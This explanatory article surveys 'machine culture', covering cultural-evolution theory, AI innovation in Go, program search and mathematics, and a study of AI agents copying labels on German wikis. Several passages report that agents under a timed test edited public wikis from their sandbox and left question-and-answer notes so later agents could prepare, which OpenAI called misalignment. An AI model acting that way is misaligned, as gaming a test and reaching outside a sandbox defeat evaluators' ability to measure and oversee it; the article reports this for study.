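# Machine culture: how AI systems create, transmit and evolve shared practices and artefacts

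## What machine culture means and where the idea came from

Machine culture is culture that machines generate or mediate. The term covers words, methods, norms and works that artificial intelligence (AI) systems produce, pass on to people and to one another, and change along the way. A small example comes from May and June 2026, when OpenAI was running AI agents through a timed test and the agents found that they could edit a few small German wikis from inside it. They started leaving notes there for other agents on the same test. Some notes called the fourth round "R4" and others called it "#4", though nobody had asked for either label. Agents that arrived at a page later mostly used whichever label was already there. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, identified this pattern from the complete record of edits. Each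 agent ran for an hour or two and remembered nothing afterwards, so a label could pass from one batch of agents to the next only through the pages.

### Culture and its three processes

Scholars have never agreed on what culture is. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) traces the word from the way of life of a particular people to its present use for values, practices, norms, symbols and tools. Researchers who treat cultural change as a form of evolution use a narrower definition, in which culture is information that can affect behaviour and that individuals acquire from others by social transmission. *Machine Culture* (2023), by Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, adopts this definition. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development, where Brinkmann works, has a short statement, also titled *Machine Culture*, in which individuals acquire the information from "other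 members of their species". That wording would exclude from culture anything a person learns from a program or a program learns from a person.

A cultural trait is a unit of culture that someone can copy, such as a word, a method, a rule or a design. An artefact is a lasting product that carries a trait, such as a text, a file, a program or an image. "R4" was a trait, and the wiki page was the artefact that carried it. Social learning is learning influenced by observing others or what they have made, so it includes reading a page as well as watching a person at work.

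In *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, Whiten, Biro and colleagues (2022) compare animals, humans and machines. They reserve the word "culture" for traditions that a community shares and keeps up over a significant time, so one act of social learning is not enough. A bumblebee that learns from another bee which flower to visit has learned socially, but evidence of cultural transmission came only when experimenters showed a behaviour passing along a chain of bees, each learning from the one before. The same test is sensible for AI agents. A word that passes through many agents in succession is much stronger evidence of cultural transmission than a single agent repeating a word from a page.

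Culture in this sense changes through variation, transmission and selection. Variation is the presence of different traits in a population, as when some pages have R4 and others #4. People add to it by inventing things, combining old ones and making mistakes. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, describe an experiment in which each participant resized the image of a handaxe to match the previous participant's as exactly as possible. People cannot see size differences of less than about 3 per cent, so small errors went unnoticed at every step, and the axes in separate chains of participants gradually drifted apart in size.

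Transmission is the passing of a trait from one individual or system to another, usually with some loss. Selection occurs when traits become more or less common because individuals adopt or keep some of them more often than others.

### Drift and biased copying

Traits can also spread or vanish by chance, a process called drift. Billiard and Alvergne (2017), in *Stochasticity in cultural evolution*, trace the mathematics to Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, who adapted it from population genetics in 1981. In the simplest version, called neutral copying, each newcomer copies a randomly chosen member of the previous group, so newcomers adopt traits in proportion to how often they see them, without preferring any. If a share *p* of the group has a trait, the expected share in the next group is also *p*, but the actual share varies around it with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1−*p*)/*N*),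 where *N* is the size of the group.

Small groups therefore lose rare practices more easily than large ones. If one person in a group of 20 uses a rare name for a tool, the chance that none of the next 20 people copies it is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent. If ten people in a group of 200 use the name, which is the same share, the chance that none of the next 200 people copies it is about one in 28,000.

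Drift is hard to establish from the outcome alone. De Marzo and colleagues cite first names among the successes of neutral models, but in *You Name It* (2012), Kessler, Maruvka and colleagues found that deterministic forces almost entirely govern the rise and fall of baby names, even though the resulting statistics look like those of pure drift. Archaeologists had a similar dispute over decorated pottery from western Germany that is more than 6,800 years old. Billiard and Alvergne recount that one team found the pottery's variety compatible with neutral copying, a second team used different statistics on the same sample and found a preference for novelty, and a later, more formal test rejected neutrality. If a neutral model fits a population of AI agents, that is good evidence that copying could have produced the pattern, but other mechanisms may fit as well.

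When copying is not neutral, the bias may come from what people copy or from the circumstances in which they copy it. A content bias favours a trait because of the trait's own characteristics. For example, Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, notes that most people in most places somewhat prefer salty food to saltless food, and that this modest preference is enough to keep salt popular. Derex and colleagues report that, in experiments with stories, people pass on negative information more readily than positive, and social information more readily than other kinds.

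A context bias depends on whom one copies, or on how many others already have the trait. *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics* gives examples of the first kind, including learning from people who are visibly good at fishing or growing yams. The standard example of the second kind is conformity, which means being disproportionately likely to copy the majority. If 70 per cent of a group ties a knot one way, a neutral copier has a 70 per cent chance of tying it that way. A conformist has a higher chance, so the minority knot tends to disappear from a group of conformists. Content and context biases can affect the same material. In *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives*, Berl, Samarasinghe and colleagues (2021) had speakers with high- and low-prestige regional accents tell a creation story, and both the accent and the kind of content influenced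 what listeners passed on.

### What is different about a language-model agent

Most of the AI systems discussed here are language models, programs that produce text piece by piece by predicting what comes next. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. They stay fixed while people use the model, so reading a page does not change them. The model's behaviour also depends on its context window, the text it can read while producing its next output. This includes its instructions, the conversation so far and any files or web pages it has opened. When the session ends, that text is lost unless some software has saved it.

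An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can act as well as answer, for example by searching the web, editing a file or running a program. Developers often give agents memory files, which are ordinary text. The agent writes a note during one session, and the software puts it into the context window of a later one. The model itself is unchanged and behaves differently only because its input is different.

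An operator can also run many copies of one model at once, with identical weights. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), which reports experiments by the AI company Anthropic, attributes every difference between agents to their context, model and scaffolding (the software around the model). When all three are alike, the agents behave alike. In one experiment, 30 agents built on the same model came online together to write a game, and 18 of them gave their separate line of work in the shared code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Anthropic attributes this to the agents' similarity, though the same result among human programmers would lead an observer to suspect copying.

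Agreement among agents is thus much weaker evidence of culture than agreement among people, and researchers disagree about whether some of these cases are culture at all. Definitions of "machine culture" also differ. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) uses the term for regularities that arise from a model's training and the conditions of its use, without social transmission. Under Brinkmann and colleagues' definition, such a regularity is a cultural trait only if the model acquired it from others through social learning.

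### Two routes from one AI system to another

Given fixed weights and a limited context window, a trait has two ways to get from one AI system to another.

A cultural trait can travel as text that the receiving system reads. One agent writes a label on a wiki, a tip on a forum or a function in a shared program, and when another agent opens the page or file, the trait enters its context window. A memory file works the same way, except that the reader is a later session of the same agent. This route takes seconds and affects only the agents that read the text. The trait can be copied this way only while the text exists, so a new agent can't pick it up from a page that a moderator has deleted.

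The other route is through training data. Developers train a later model on material that includes AI-written text, and the trait becomes encoded in the model's weights. This takes months, but afterwards every copy of the new model has the trait, including copies that never see the original text. Brinkmann and colleagues considered it inevitable that future models would train on a mixture of human and machine content. They also warned of model collapse, in which repeated training on machine-made data narrows a model's output to very few traits. Human feedback also enters by this route, because people select among machine behaviours when they rate a model's answers and developers train on the ratings.

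The same practice can spread by more than one route. If a developer trained a model on a copy of the German wikis, the model might use "R4" unprompted, and a researcher who later saw the term could not tell from the word alone that agents had once copied it from one another.

Whiten and colleagues describe an older branch of robotics in which each robot in a swarm sends its neighbours some of its control parameters, the settings that determine how it acts, along with an estimate of how well they work. Each robot then adopts the best-rated parameters it receives, with small random changes. This is roughly like language-model agents giving each other parts of their weights, which they do not ordinarily do. That is why the text they leave behind is so informative.

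### The argument of 2023

One of Brinkmann and colleagues' two premises is that culture evolves by variation, transmission and selection, so a large shift in any of these can change a culture quickly. Their examples come from Europe between 1300 and 1600, when gunpowder arrived from China and added a new trait, the printing press changed transmission, and a revived interest in Classical ideals changed what people selected.

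The other premise is that intelligent machines now take part in all three processes. The paper opens with four examples:

- Image generators such as DALL·E combine concepts that people had kept apart, as in a picture of an armchair in the shape of an avocado.
- AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, found strategies that human professionals then learned from.
- Chatbots such as ChatGPT pass on what people have written, and in doing so change which human skills are valuable.
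- Recommender systems on shopping, streaming and social sites influence what people see and whom they meet.

The authors conclude from this that machines are changing how culture evolves, as well as adding items to it. The printing press reproduced whatever printers gave it, whereas a chatbot can come up with a phrase and repeat it to millions of people. A later version of the chatbot can then learn from the text in which those people used the phrase.

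Both premises have critics. Jansson (2026), in *The dynamics of cultural systems*, compares several schools of thought, including cultural attraction theory, which puts little weight on selection. On that view, people mostly rebuild a story rather than copy it, and their versions resemble each other because rebuilding pulls them towards the same forms, known as attractors. Jansson also objects to studying traits one at a time. Until 1967 Swedes drove on the left, but in cars that also had the steering wheel on the left, because most came from countries that drove on the right. This made overtaking dangerous and may have helped bring about the switch to driving on the right, which nobody could have understood by studying either trait alone. Brinkmann and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy with biology is contested, and they treat the three processes as a useful framework, not necessarily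 as separate mechanisms.

A model that learned from human works may contribute variation only by rearranging them. The 2023 paper leaves open whether this is true of image generators, but describes programs that learn by playing against themselves as a clear exception.

The argument seems weakest in the step to its conclusion. Showing that machines take part in a process does not establish how much they change it, and the paper lists measurement as an open problem. It gives the example of work on "filter bubbles", in which researchers first treated ranking algorithms as the decisive influence on what people read online and later gave more weight to people's own choices.

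The paper therefore lists "tentative conjectures". The table below shows those that later evidence can bear on most directly, and its last column gives the kind of observation that would count as evidence.

| Process | Conjecture | What would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Learning at great scale and speed produces solutions that are culturally alien to humans | Machine solutions absent from the human record, and whether people take them up |
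| Variation | Broad knowledge allows combinations beyond the human horizon | Comparisons of the novelty and quality of human and machine work |
| Variation | Machine creativity draws people into creative work or crowds them out | Counts of human contributors before and after |
| Transmission | Chatbots pass on documented knowledge more faithfully | What survives repeated retelling by models |
| Transmission | Models amplify or reduce the human biases they reproduce | The direction in which retold content moves |
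| Selection | Training on human feedback brings models closer to human goals, but may also spread highly believable myths | What raters reward when it conflicts with the truth |
| Selection | As machines learn from machine-made content, selection of that content becomes the main driver of cultural evolution | The share of machine-made text in training data, and which of its traits persist |

The conjectures are not equally testable. "Amplify or reduce" covers every result except no change, and so does drawing people in or crowding them out. Evidence can show which direction the effect takes, but it can hardly refute these conjectures. The claims about alien solutions, faithful transmission and machine-made content as the main driver are more specific, so evidence could more easily count against them.

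The first of these has already been tested in simulation. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) reports simulations of 20 generations with 20 agents each, in which every agent could use a short-sighted strategy or a better one that was hard to discover. Five "machine" agents in the first generation had more attempts than the simulated humans and a weaker bias towards the short-sighted strategy. The simulated humans then adopted the better strategy and kept it, even where discovery was very difficult. When the strategy was also hard to pass on, it died out. Although the result comes from simulated people, it suggests a limit that the conjecture leaves out, which is that an alien solution has to be teachable to last.

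### From human culture to exchange among agents

The 2023 paper is mostly about machines acting on human culture. It discusses selection at three levels, all involving people: machines select what people learn, people select how machines behave, and people and machines compete for the same roles. AI systems learn from other AI systems mainly through training data. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the 2023 paper, restates the idea in much the same way.

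Before 2023, researchers in other fields had already studied transmission from machine to machine, both in the robot swarms and in a long line of work on the origins of language. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) describes the central tool of the work on language origins, the iterated learning model, in which each generation of simulated agents learns a language from a limited number of examples that the previous generation produced. Unlike those agents, which started with no human language, a language model starts with an enormous amount of human culture in its weights.

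Researchers have since begun to study language-model agents that pass practices to one another. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) summarises two early experiments from 2024. Vallinder and Hughes had the more successful players of a giving game advise newly created agents on strategy, and Perez and colleagues let models pass stories along social networks. The range of traits studied has widened quickly in 2026. In *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models* (2026), five agents coin words for unfamiliar objects until only one word is left for each. The agents in *TerraLingua* (2026) reuse artefacts in a shared simulated world, and *Mind Viruses* (2026) tracks ideas that lead agents to spread them.

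The meaning of the term has changed along with the experiments. *From the Physics of Society to a Sociology of Artificial Agents* (2026) describes culture among machines as information and behavioural patterns that machines transmit, alter and select among themselves, possibly with results that no person designed. It also advises researchers to ask which collective patterns they can measure rather than whether AI is like a human being.

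Nearly all of this evidence comes from laboratories, where the researcher decides what each agent sees, or from platforms that people built for agents. De Marzo and colleagues describe the wiki episode as, to their knowledge, the first documented case of agents cooperating on a medium that nobody had designed for them. The agents coined, read and repeated the labels, while the moderator deleted the pages, typically about two weeks after an agent had created them.

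## How AI systems produce new cultural traits

An agent on the German wikis had to coin "R4", short for "round 4", before others could copy it. That abbreviation took little inventiveness, but AI systems have also produced game strategies, programs and proofs that no person had come up with. They do this in two main ways. In search with feedback, a system proposes candidates, scores them, keeps those that score well and repeats the process. In recombination, a system combines concepts learned from human works. Many recent systems use both methods, and the mix affects how far the results can depart from human practice.

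### Search with feedback

The best-known example of search is AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five in 2016. Players traditionally secure territory along the edges of the board early in a game, but AlphaGo placed its 37th move in the second game further towards the centre. AlphaGo had a model of human play, which, according to Brinkmann and colleagues, gave a probability of 1 in 10,000 that a human would play this move.

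AlphaGo first learned to reproduce human moves from a large database of games. It then played against itself, trying moves that looked promising but uncertain and evaluating how well they worked. Each round of play improved the program, which then played the next round. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days and reached a superhuman level. During training, it rediscovered strategies that people already used, which suggests that part of the human tradition reflects the game itself and not just historical accident.

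Search can produce solutions outside a tradition because it evaluates proposals by their results. In Go, for example, the rules determine who has won, so a strange winning move counts as much as a familiar one. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that nobody can play millions of games, so human players rely on solutions that others have handed down, and their innovations tend to stay close to what earlier generations tried.

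The method needs a reliable score that is easy to compute, which exists for Go but not for short stories. If developers train a program to score stories by imitating human judges, the method again depends on human taste.

### Evolving a varied population of programs

Researchers now apply the same kind of search to computer programs, using a language model to propose changes. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes one such system, AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve maintains a population of programs, has a language model trained on human code alter some of the better ones, and scores each new version by running it.

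A search like this can easily get stuck. If it always alters the best program so far, the whole population soon consists of close relatives of that program, and the search never develops a different approach that needs several improvements before it works well. AlphaEvolve has a method for preventing this, but its developers mention it only briefly, as *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes. Papers on later systems describe their methods in more detail.

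*AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs three searches, called islands, at the same time. On each island, a language-model agent edits a program, experiments with it and submits it for a formal score. Each island sorts its scored programs into a grid by features such as complexity, with ten bins for each feature. A new program enters a cell only if the cell is empty or the program scores higher than the one already there.

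Suppose a simple program scores 80 and a complex one scores 60. The complex program would soon drop out of a single ranking, but in the grid it competes only with programs of similar complexity, so it stays available for later improvement.

The islands form a ring. After a fixed number of submissions, an agent sees some of the best programs from the two neighbouring islands and can use or ignore them. The islands can therefore develop different approaches for a while and still borrow from each other.

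*RankEvolve* (2026) applies a similar grid to programs for retrieving documents, and one of the grid's two dimensions is how much a program differs from the rest of the population. Some evidence suggests that such grids help. *CodeEvolve* (2025) compared two kinds of grid with a rule that admitted any program that beat the worst one in the population, and found that the system needed a grid to surpass AlphaEvolve's results.

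Peng and colleagues tested their system on a packing problem. Items with sizes from 20 to 100 arrive one at a time, and a program must immediately place each in a bin that holds 150, using as few bins as possible. The search started from a standard rule called Best Fit, which chooses the fullest bin that still has room. On test problems the agents had not seen, Best Fit exceeded a theoretical lower bound on the number of bins by 5.8 per cent. A rule found by FunSearch, an earlier program-evolving system, exceeded it by 5.3 per cent. The programs from AgenticEvolve averaged 2.9 to 4.1 per cent above it, depending on the language model.

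In one run, the agent first generated 400 practice sequences to see where Best Fit wasted space. It found that 58 per cent of the waste was in bins with less than 20 units left, too little for any item to fit. It then estimated *U*(*L*), the space a bin with *L* units left is expected to end up wasting. Putting an item of size *s* into that bin changes its expected waste from *U*(*L*) to *U*(*L* − *s*), so the agent wrote a rule that picks the bin with the highest *U*(*L*) − *U*(*L* − *s*).

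For example, suppose an item of size 40 could go into a bin with 55 units left or one with 90. Best Fit picks the first and leaves 15 units that no item can fill. If a bin with plenty of room wastes about 9 units on average, the first choice raises expected waste from 9 to 15, while the second leaves it at about 9, so the new rule picks the second bin. The agent's first submission cut the excess on the hidden scoring problems from 6.55 to 5.39 per cent.

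Valuing a choice by its expected future cost is an old idea in optimisation, and it was probably in the model's training data. The new part was the curve, which the agent fitted to these items by experiment. The experiments account for most of the improvement. When Peng and colleagues kept the islands and the grid but stopped the agents from experimenting, the average excess on the unseen test problems was between 5.1 and 5.6 per cent, about the same as for FunSearch's rule.

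An AI system can improve a program's score without introducing a new idea. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) classified the edits in 121 runs of four program-evolving systems. The most common edits adjusted numerical settings. Changes to a program's basic structure were rarer, but their odds of improving the score were about 1.5 times those of other edits. In a typical run, about 30 per cent of the lines of code that the model added were identical to ones it had deleted earlier in the same lineage.

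Pelleriti and colleagues also took 15 programs from the middle of runs on mathematical tasks and let a conventional optimiser adjust only their numerical settings. With 24 evaluations per program, this tuning matched or beat the run's final best score in 13 cases, so it could have replaced much of the later evolution on these tasks. To know whether such a system has produced a new method, one has to read the program as well as its score.

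### Recombination and the mathematics of 2026

The parts that AI systems recombine come from human tradition. The image generator behind the avocado armchair had learned what avocados and armchairs look like from pictures made by people. Language models learn mainly by predicting what people wrote, so by default they tend to produce typical continuations.

The combinations can still be new. A thousand concepts make 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three, far more than people could have examined. Language models have also learned from many fields and languages, whereas specialists tend to know one field well. Because of this breadth, Brinkmann and colleagues conjecture that models may find combinations people would not reach. They also cite programs that generated pictures while avoiding every established art movement, although the programs needed those human movements as a reference.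 Evaluators judged the pictures more creative than prestigious contemporary works.

Most combinations of ideas are useless, so a system needs a way to find the good ones. Mathematics is a good field for studying what recombination can do because it has a strict test, which is whether a proof is valid.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the manuscripts fully solved 63 per cent of the problems and solved special cases of another 27 per cent.

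OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published results on roughly one in eleven. According to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026), nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, and each result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average. Any search therefore happened mostly within one agent's work on one problem, rather than across a large population of programs as in AlphaEvolve.

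Many of the results came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Leech and colleagues give the share as 42 per cent, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts it at about a third. As with the rules of Go, familiarity makes no difference to a proof checker. But the checker does not necessarily guide the discovery. For a smaller release in August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the model found the arguments, people used it to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then translated the arguments into Lean.

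Several mathematicians recognised their own work in the results. One of them, Roman Sauer, has a favourite trick of replacing a manifold, a kind of geometric space, with an object from a different field, ergodic theory. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he reports finding this trick, and two papers that rely on it, in the model's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He calls the solutions deeply creative.

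In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes something similar in the August release. The problem is how fast the chance of winning every copy of a game falls as the number of copies grows, when players share quantum entanglement and play all the copies at once. In 2016 Yuen proved a slower rate of decline than the exponential one that mathematicians hoped to establish. The model's proof of the exponential rate builds on Yuen's paper and overcomes its limits with techniques that, Yuen says, specialists in two other fields probably know between them.

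A model can also combine known ideas in a way that departs from a field's usual approach. One of the October papers concerns Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation built from whole numbers, unknowns, additions and multiplications has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians settled the whole-number version in 1970. Leech and colleagues explain that the version for fractions stayed open because nobody could define the whole numbers within the fractions using a suitable kind of formula. The model's proof does not need such a definition.

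The release also included a 199-page proof about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The proof ruled out zeros in a strip where mathematicians had previously excluded them only from a narrowing sliver. The paper contains a new sieve, a tool for studying primes, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Nobody had worked out how to use them together, and this seems a fair description of what recombination can achieve at its best.

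It is hard to say how typical these cases are. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published the prompts and short summaries of the model's attempts for only ten results. For the rest, readers have to infer from the finished proof where an idea came from. A proof becomes a cultural trait only once others learn from it, and mathematicians had barely begun to do so when these reactions appeared.

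### Better works and less variety

In fiction, many answers to the same request can be good. If many writers consult a model that favours typical answers, each may get useful help while their works become more alike.

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to each write an eight-sentence story. One group wrote unaided, another could request one story idea from the language model GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories. Those from the five-idea group scored 8.1 per cent higher on novelty than the unaided stories and 9.0 per cent higher on usefulness, which included suitability for the audience. Less creative writers gained the most.

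Doshi and Hauser also measured how closely each story resembled the others in its group. Stories by writers who could request one idea were 10.7 per cent more similar to one another than the unaided stories. Because they assigned access to the model at random, the experiment is good evidence that access caused both effects. It does not show how large the effects would be for novels, or for writers who discuss a draft with a model at length.

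Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that the problem largely remains when writers use different models. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests of the kind that people make to chatbots and collected 50 answers per request from each model, using settings that encourage varied output. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Average similarity between the answers of different models was also high, at 0.71 to 0.82. When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, most answers from all 25 models compared it to a river or a weaver.

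Plausible causes include overlapping training data and training on other models' output. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so its percentages may not hold for current models.

### Measuring one work and measuring the whole set

Every work in a set can improve while the set loses variety. Suppose four people each write a story, first alone and then with help from the same model. A reader rates each story's quality from 1 to 10 and its tone from 0 (comic) to 10 (tragic).

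| Writer | Quality alone | Quality with AI | Tone alone | Tone with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| D | 5 | 6 | 9 | 6 |

With AI, every story gets better, and average quality rises from 5 to 6.25. But variety, measured as the average difference in tone between pairs of stories, falls from 4.33 to 1. The four stories make six pairs, and the differences add up to 26 for the stories written alone and 6 for those written with AI.

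Average quality cannot measure this loss, because it depends only on each story's own score. If all four writers handed in copies of writer B's second story, average quality would rise to 7 and variety would fall to zero. The average difference does not measure quality, so four terrible stories with very different tones would score high on it.

Novelty ratings also measure each story individually. A reader may find a story about a talking lighthouse original until they see three more like it. Readers can therefore rate each AI-assisted story as more novel even as the stories become more alike.

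Real studies need a broader measure than tone. Researchers often have a model turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then compare the lists. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, but the result depends on which differences the embedding picks up. Work by Pelleriti and colleagues shows how much the choice of measure can matter. They went back to 36 points where a search had found a new best program and gave a model the same prompt ten times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically reached 76 per cent of the original's score. Comparing the programs' exact text would therefore suggest much more variety than comparing their scores. The grid in a program-evolving system has a similar weakness, because two programs that use the same idea can occupy different cells if one is more complex.

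Some developers try to increase variety by changing which models generate the proposals. *DEI* (2026) combines models from different families in one evolutionary search, whereas AlphaEvolve paired a larger and a smaller model from the same family. Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that mixing families may add less variety than developers hope, at least for open-ended writing. A system that evolves programs can also compare each new candidate with those it has kept. Writers who separately ask a chatbot for ideas usually cannot make this comparison, because they do not see one another's drafts.

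## How agents copy from the text they can see

The record of the German wikis includes the full text of each page after every edit, even for pages that the moderator later deleted. De Marzo and colleagues used it to reconstruct what each agent could have read just before it wrote, information that researchers who study copying among people seldom have. They compared this text with three choices that an arriving agent had to make: which page to write on, what username to take and how to phrase a note.

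### The test and the wikis

Each agent worked in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate it from other systems, and had to find a number on a public statistics website. After each answer, the agent waited, typically for 10 to 90 minutes, and then received a variation of the same question, for five or six rounds in all. Several agents received the same task at about the same time, so an agent in its fourth round could write down its questions and answers, and an agent still in its second round could use them to prepare. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident in which its AI agents went rogue* that it considered the episode an instance of misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that departs from what people intended.

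The sandbox allowed plain web requests, and the wikis happened to accept edits in that form. The main wiki was about 25 years old and had received about ten edits in the previous 20 years, according to Lacsina's *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet*. Anyone could create a page or add to one. The wiki had no directory of pages and no search function that the agents used, and when their activity ended, 88 per cent of its pages had no links from other pages. An agent could find a page by guessing its name or by checking the feed, which listed the latest edits, newest first.

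The pages lasted much longer than the agents. When the activity stopped on 22 June, 4,024 pages had been created and only 292 of them were missing because of deletion. Agents that arrived late could still read most of what earlier ones had left.

The full record has 13,661 edits under 3,099 usernames, excluding human accounts. Many of those usernames belonged to agents that only posted links to a government data set and had no timed questions to answer. De Marzo and colleagues therefore analysed the 1,201 usernames that wrote at least once on a page about a test task, which together made 5,929 edits. Their conclusions stayed the same when they repeated the analysis with every username. Usernames don't correspond exactly to agents, since an agent could rename itself and a few agents shared generic names.

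### Where to write

About a third of the agents created a new page with their first edit on a task, and the rest added to an existing page. When agents added to a page that was new to them, they chose one from the last 100 lines of the feed 89 per cent of the time.

A page that agents had edited several times could appear on several of those lines. De Marzo and colleagues plotted the chance that an agent chose a page against the page's share of the 100 lines. The fitted slope was 0.87, where 1 would mean that agents chose pages exactly in proportion to their share and 0 would mean that the share made no difference. A page that filled a fifth of the lines received about a fifth of the choices.

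Pages with many lines in the feed also tend to be popular, so the researchers measured the two effects separately. Among pages that had attracted similar numbers of agents so far, a page with ten lines in the feed was about eight times as likely to be chosen as a page with one. Among pages with similar numbers of lines, popularity had a much weaker effect. The chance of being chosen roughly doubled once a page had a few authors, then stayed flat up to fifty authors.

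They then built a simulation with a single free parameter. Simulated agents arrive one at a time, and each makes as many edits and visits as many pages as a real agent did. Whenever an agent needs a page it has not used, it creates one with probability 0.26 and otherwise picks one of the last 100 feed lines at random. A page that appears in 20 of those lines is therefore chosen with probability 0.74 × 0.20, or about 15 per cent. Each edit puts the page back at the top of the feed, which makes another visit more likely. As a result, a few pages attract many agents even though no simulated agent prefers any page.

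| Agents that met on a page | Share of pages in the record | Share of pages in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 | 21% | 19% |
| At least 10 | 9.7% | 8.4% |
| At least 20 | 3.1% | 2.8% |
| At least 40 | 0.7% | 0.5% |

This is a real test of the model because 0.26 is the rate at which the agents created pages, and the researchers did not adjust it to fit the figures in the table.

De Marzo and colleagues' suggestion that agents ignored what the pages were about is less certain. Agents with the same task arrived at about the same time, so a page that filled the feed probably often concerned a newcomer's task. An agent looking for relevant pages could produce much the same pattern as one picking lines at random. The analysis counts every page in the feed as a candidate, whatever its task, so it does not distinguish between the two explanations.

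### What to call itself

The wiki prompted each editor for a username, and the test gave no guidance on choosing one. The agents joined capitalised pieces, as in "OpenAIResearchHelperMay08", which contains Open, AI, Research, Helper and May. The 1,201 usernames contain 4,128 pieces, but only 256 different ones. "Open" appears in 432 of the names and "Agent" in 295.

For eight common pieces of names, De Marzo and colleagues compared a newcomer's choice with the names it could have seen. If 20 per cent of the last 30 names contained "Scout", about 20 per cent of newcomers used "Scout" too. Older names had little influence. When the researchers fitted the last 30 names and the 30 before them together, the recent names had a coefficient of 0.83 and the older ones 0.19. This means that when a piece's share of the recent names was ten percentage points higher, and its share of the older names was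 the same, newcomers were 8.3 points more likely to use it. In a separate fit, names on the page where the newcomer first wrote had a coefficient of 0.64, and names in the feed had one of 0.37.

The model for names is a standard neutral copying model with some invention added. Each newcomer builds a name from three pieces. With probability 0.07 a piece is brand new, and otherwise the newcomer copies it at random from the last 30 names. The chance that any one piece is "Scout" is therefore

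*P*(Scout) = (1 − 0.07) × (share of "Scout" among the visible pieces).

Suppose 9 of the 90 visible pieces are "Scout", each in a different name. Each new piece is then "Scout" with probability 0.93 × 0.1 = 0.093, so a new three-piece name contains it at least once with probability 1 − 0.907³, or about 25 per cent. This is close to the 30 per cent of visible names that contain it.

The simulation produced 252 different pieces, against 256 in the record, and its most common piece appeared in 477 names, against 432. De Marzo and colleagues chose the invention rate of 0.07 to fit those two numbers, so the matches are weaker evidence than they look. The first follows almost entirely from arithmetic, since 1,201 names of three pieces each, with 7 per cent of the pieces invented, give 252 new pieces. The simulation also reproduces how common the other pieces were, from the rare to the very frequent,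 which is better evidence.

About two of the five most common pieces changed from one day to the next. "Watcher" was common on 17 June, and "Scout" and "OECD" were common on 20 June. De Marzo and colleagues say that nothing distinguished the popular pieces except that somebody had used them first. But "OECD" may have been common for another reason. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development was one of the sources of the test questions, so an agent with an OECD question might have used the name without seeing it on the wiki.

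### How to phrase a note

Wording gives the best evidence of copying, because some of the words did not exist until an agent coined them. De Marzo and colleagues found 17 pairs of competing forms that served the same purpose. When a username first used either form in a pair, they compared that choice with the share of each form already on the page.

| Kind of choice | Cases | Example | Slope | Average sum of the two floors |
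|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names coined on the wiki | 2 | "R4" or "#4" | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| Near-synonyms | 7 | "relay" or "bridge" | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| Habits of typography and style | 8 | "CONFIRMED" or "confirmed" | 0.86 | 0.28 |

A floor is the chance that an agent writes one form when every example it can see uses the other. Agents that saw only "#4" wrote "R4" about 5 per cent of the time, and those that saw only "confirmed" wrote "CONFIRMED" 14 per cent of the time. De Marzo and colleagues interpret the floor as the model's own habit. That would explain why the floor is lower for "R4", a newly coined label, than for capital letters, which a model may use anyway.

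The rule for writing form A rather than form B is

*P*(A) = floor_A + (1 − floor_A − floor_B) × (share of A in view).

Suppose the floors are 0.05 for "R4" and 0.04 for "#4", and 60 per cent of the labels on the page are "R4". In 5 per cent of cases the agent writes "R4" whatever the page contains, and in 4 per cent it writes "#4". In the remaining 91 per cent it copies labels in proportion to their share of the page. The chance of "R4" is 0.05 + 0.91 × 0.6 = 0.596, almost the same as its share.

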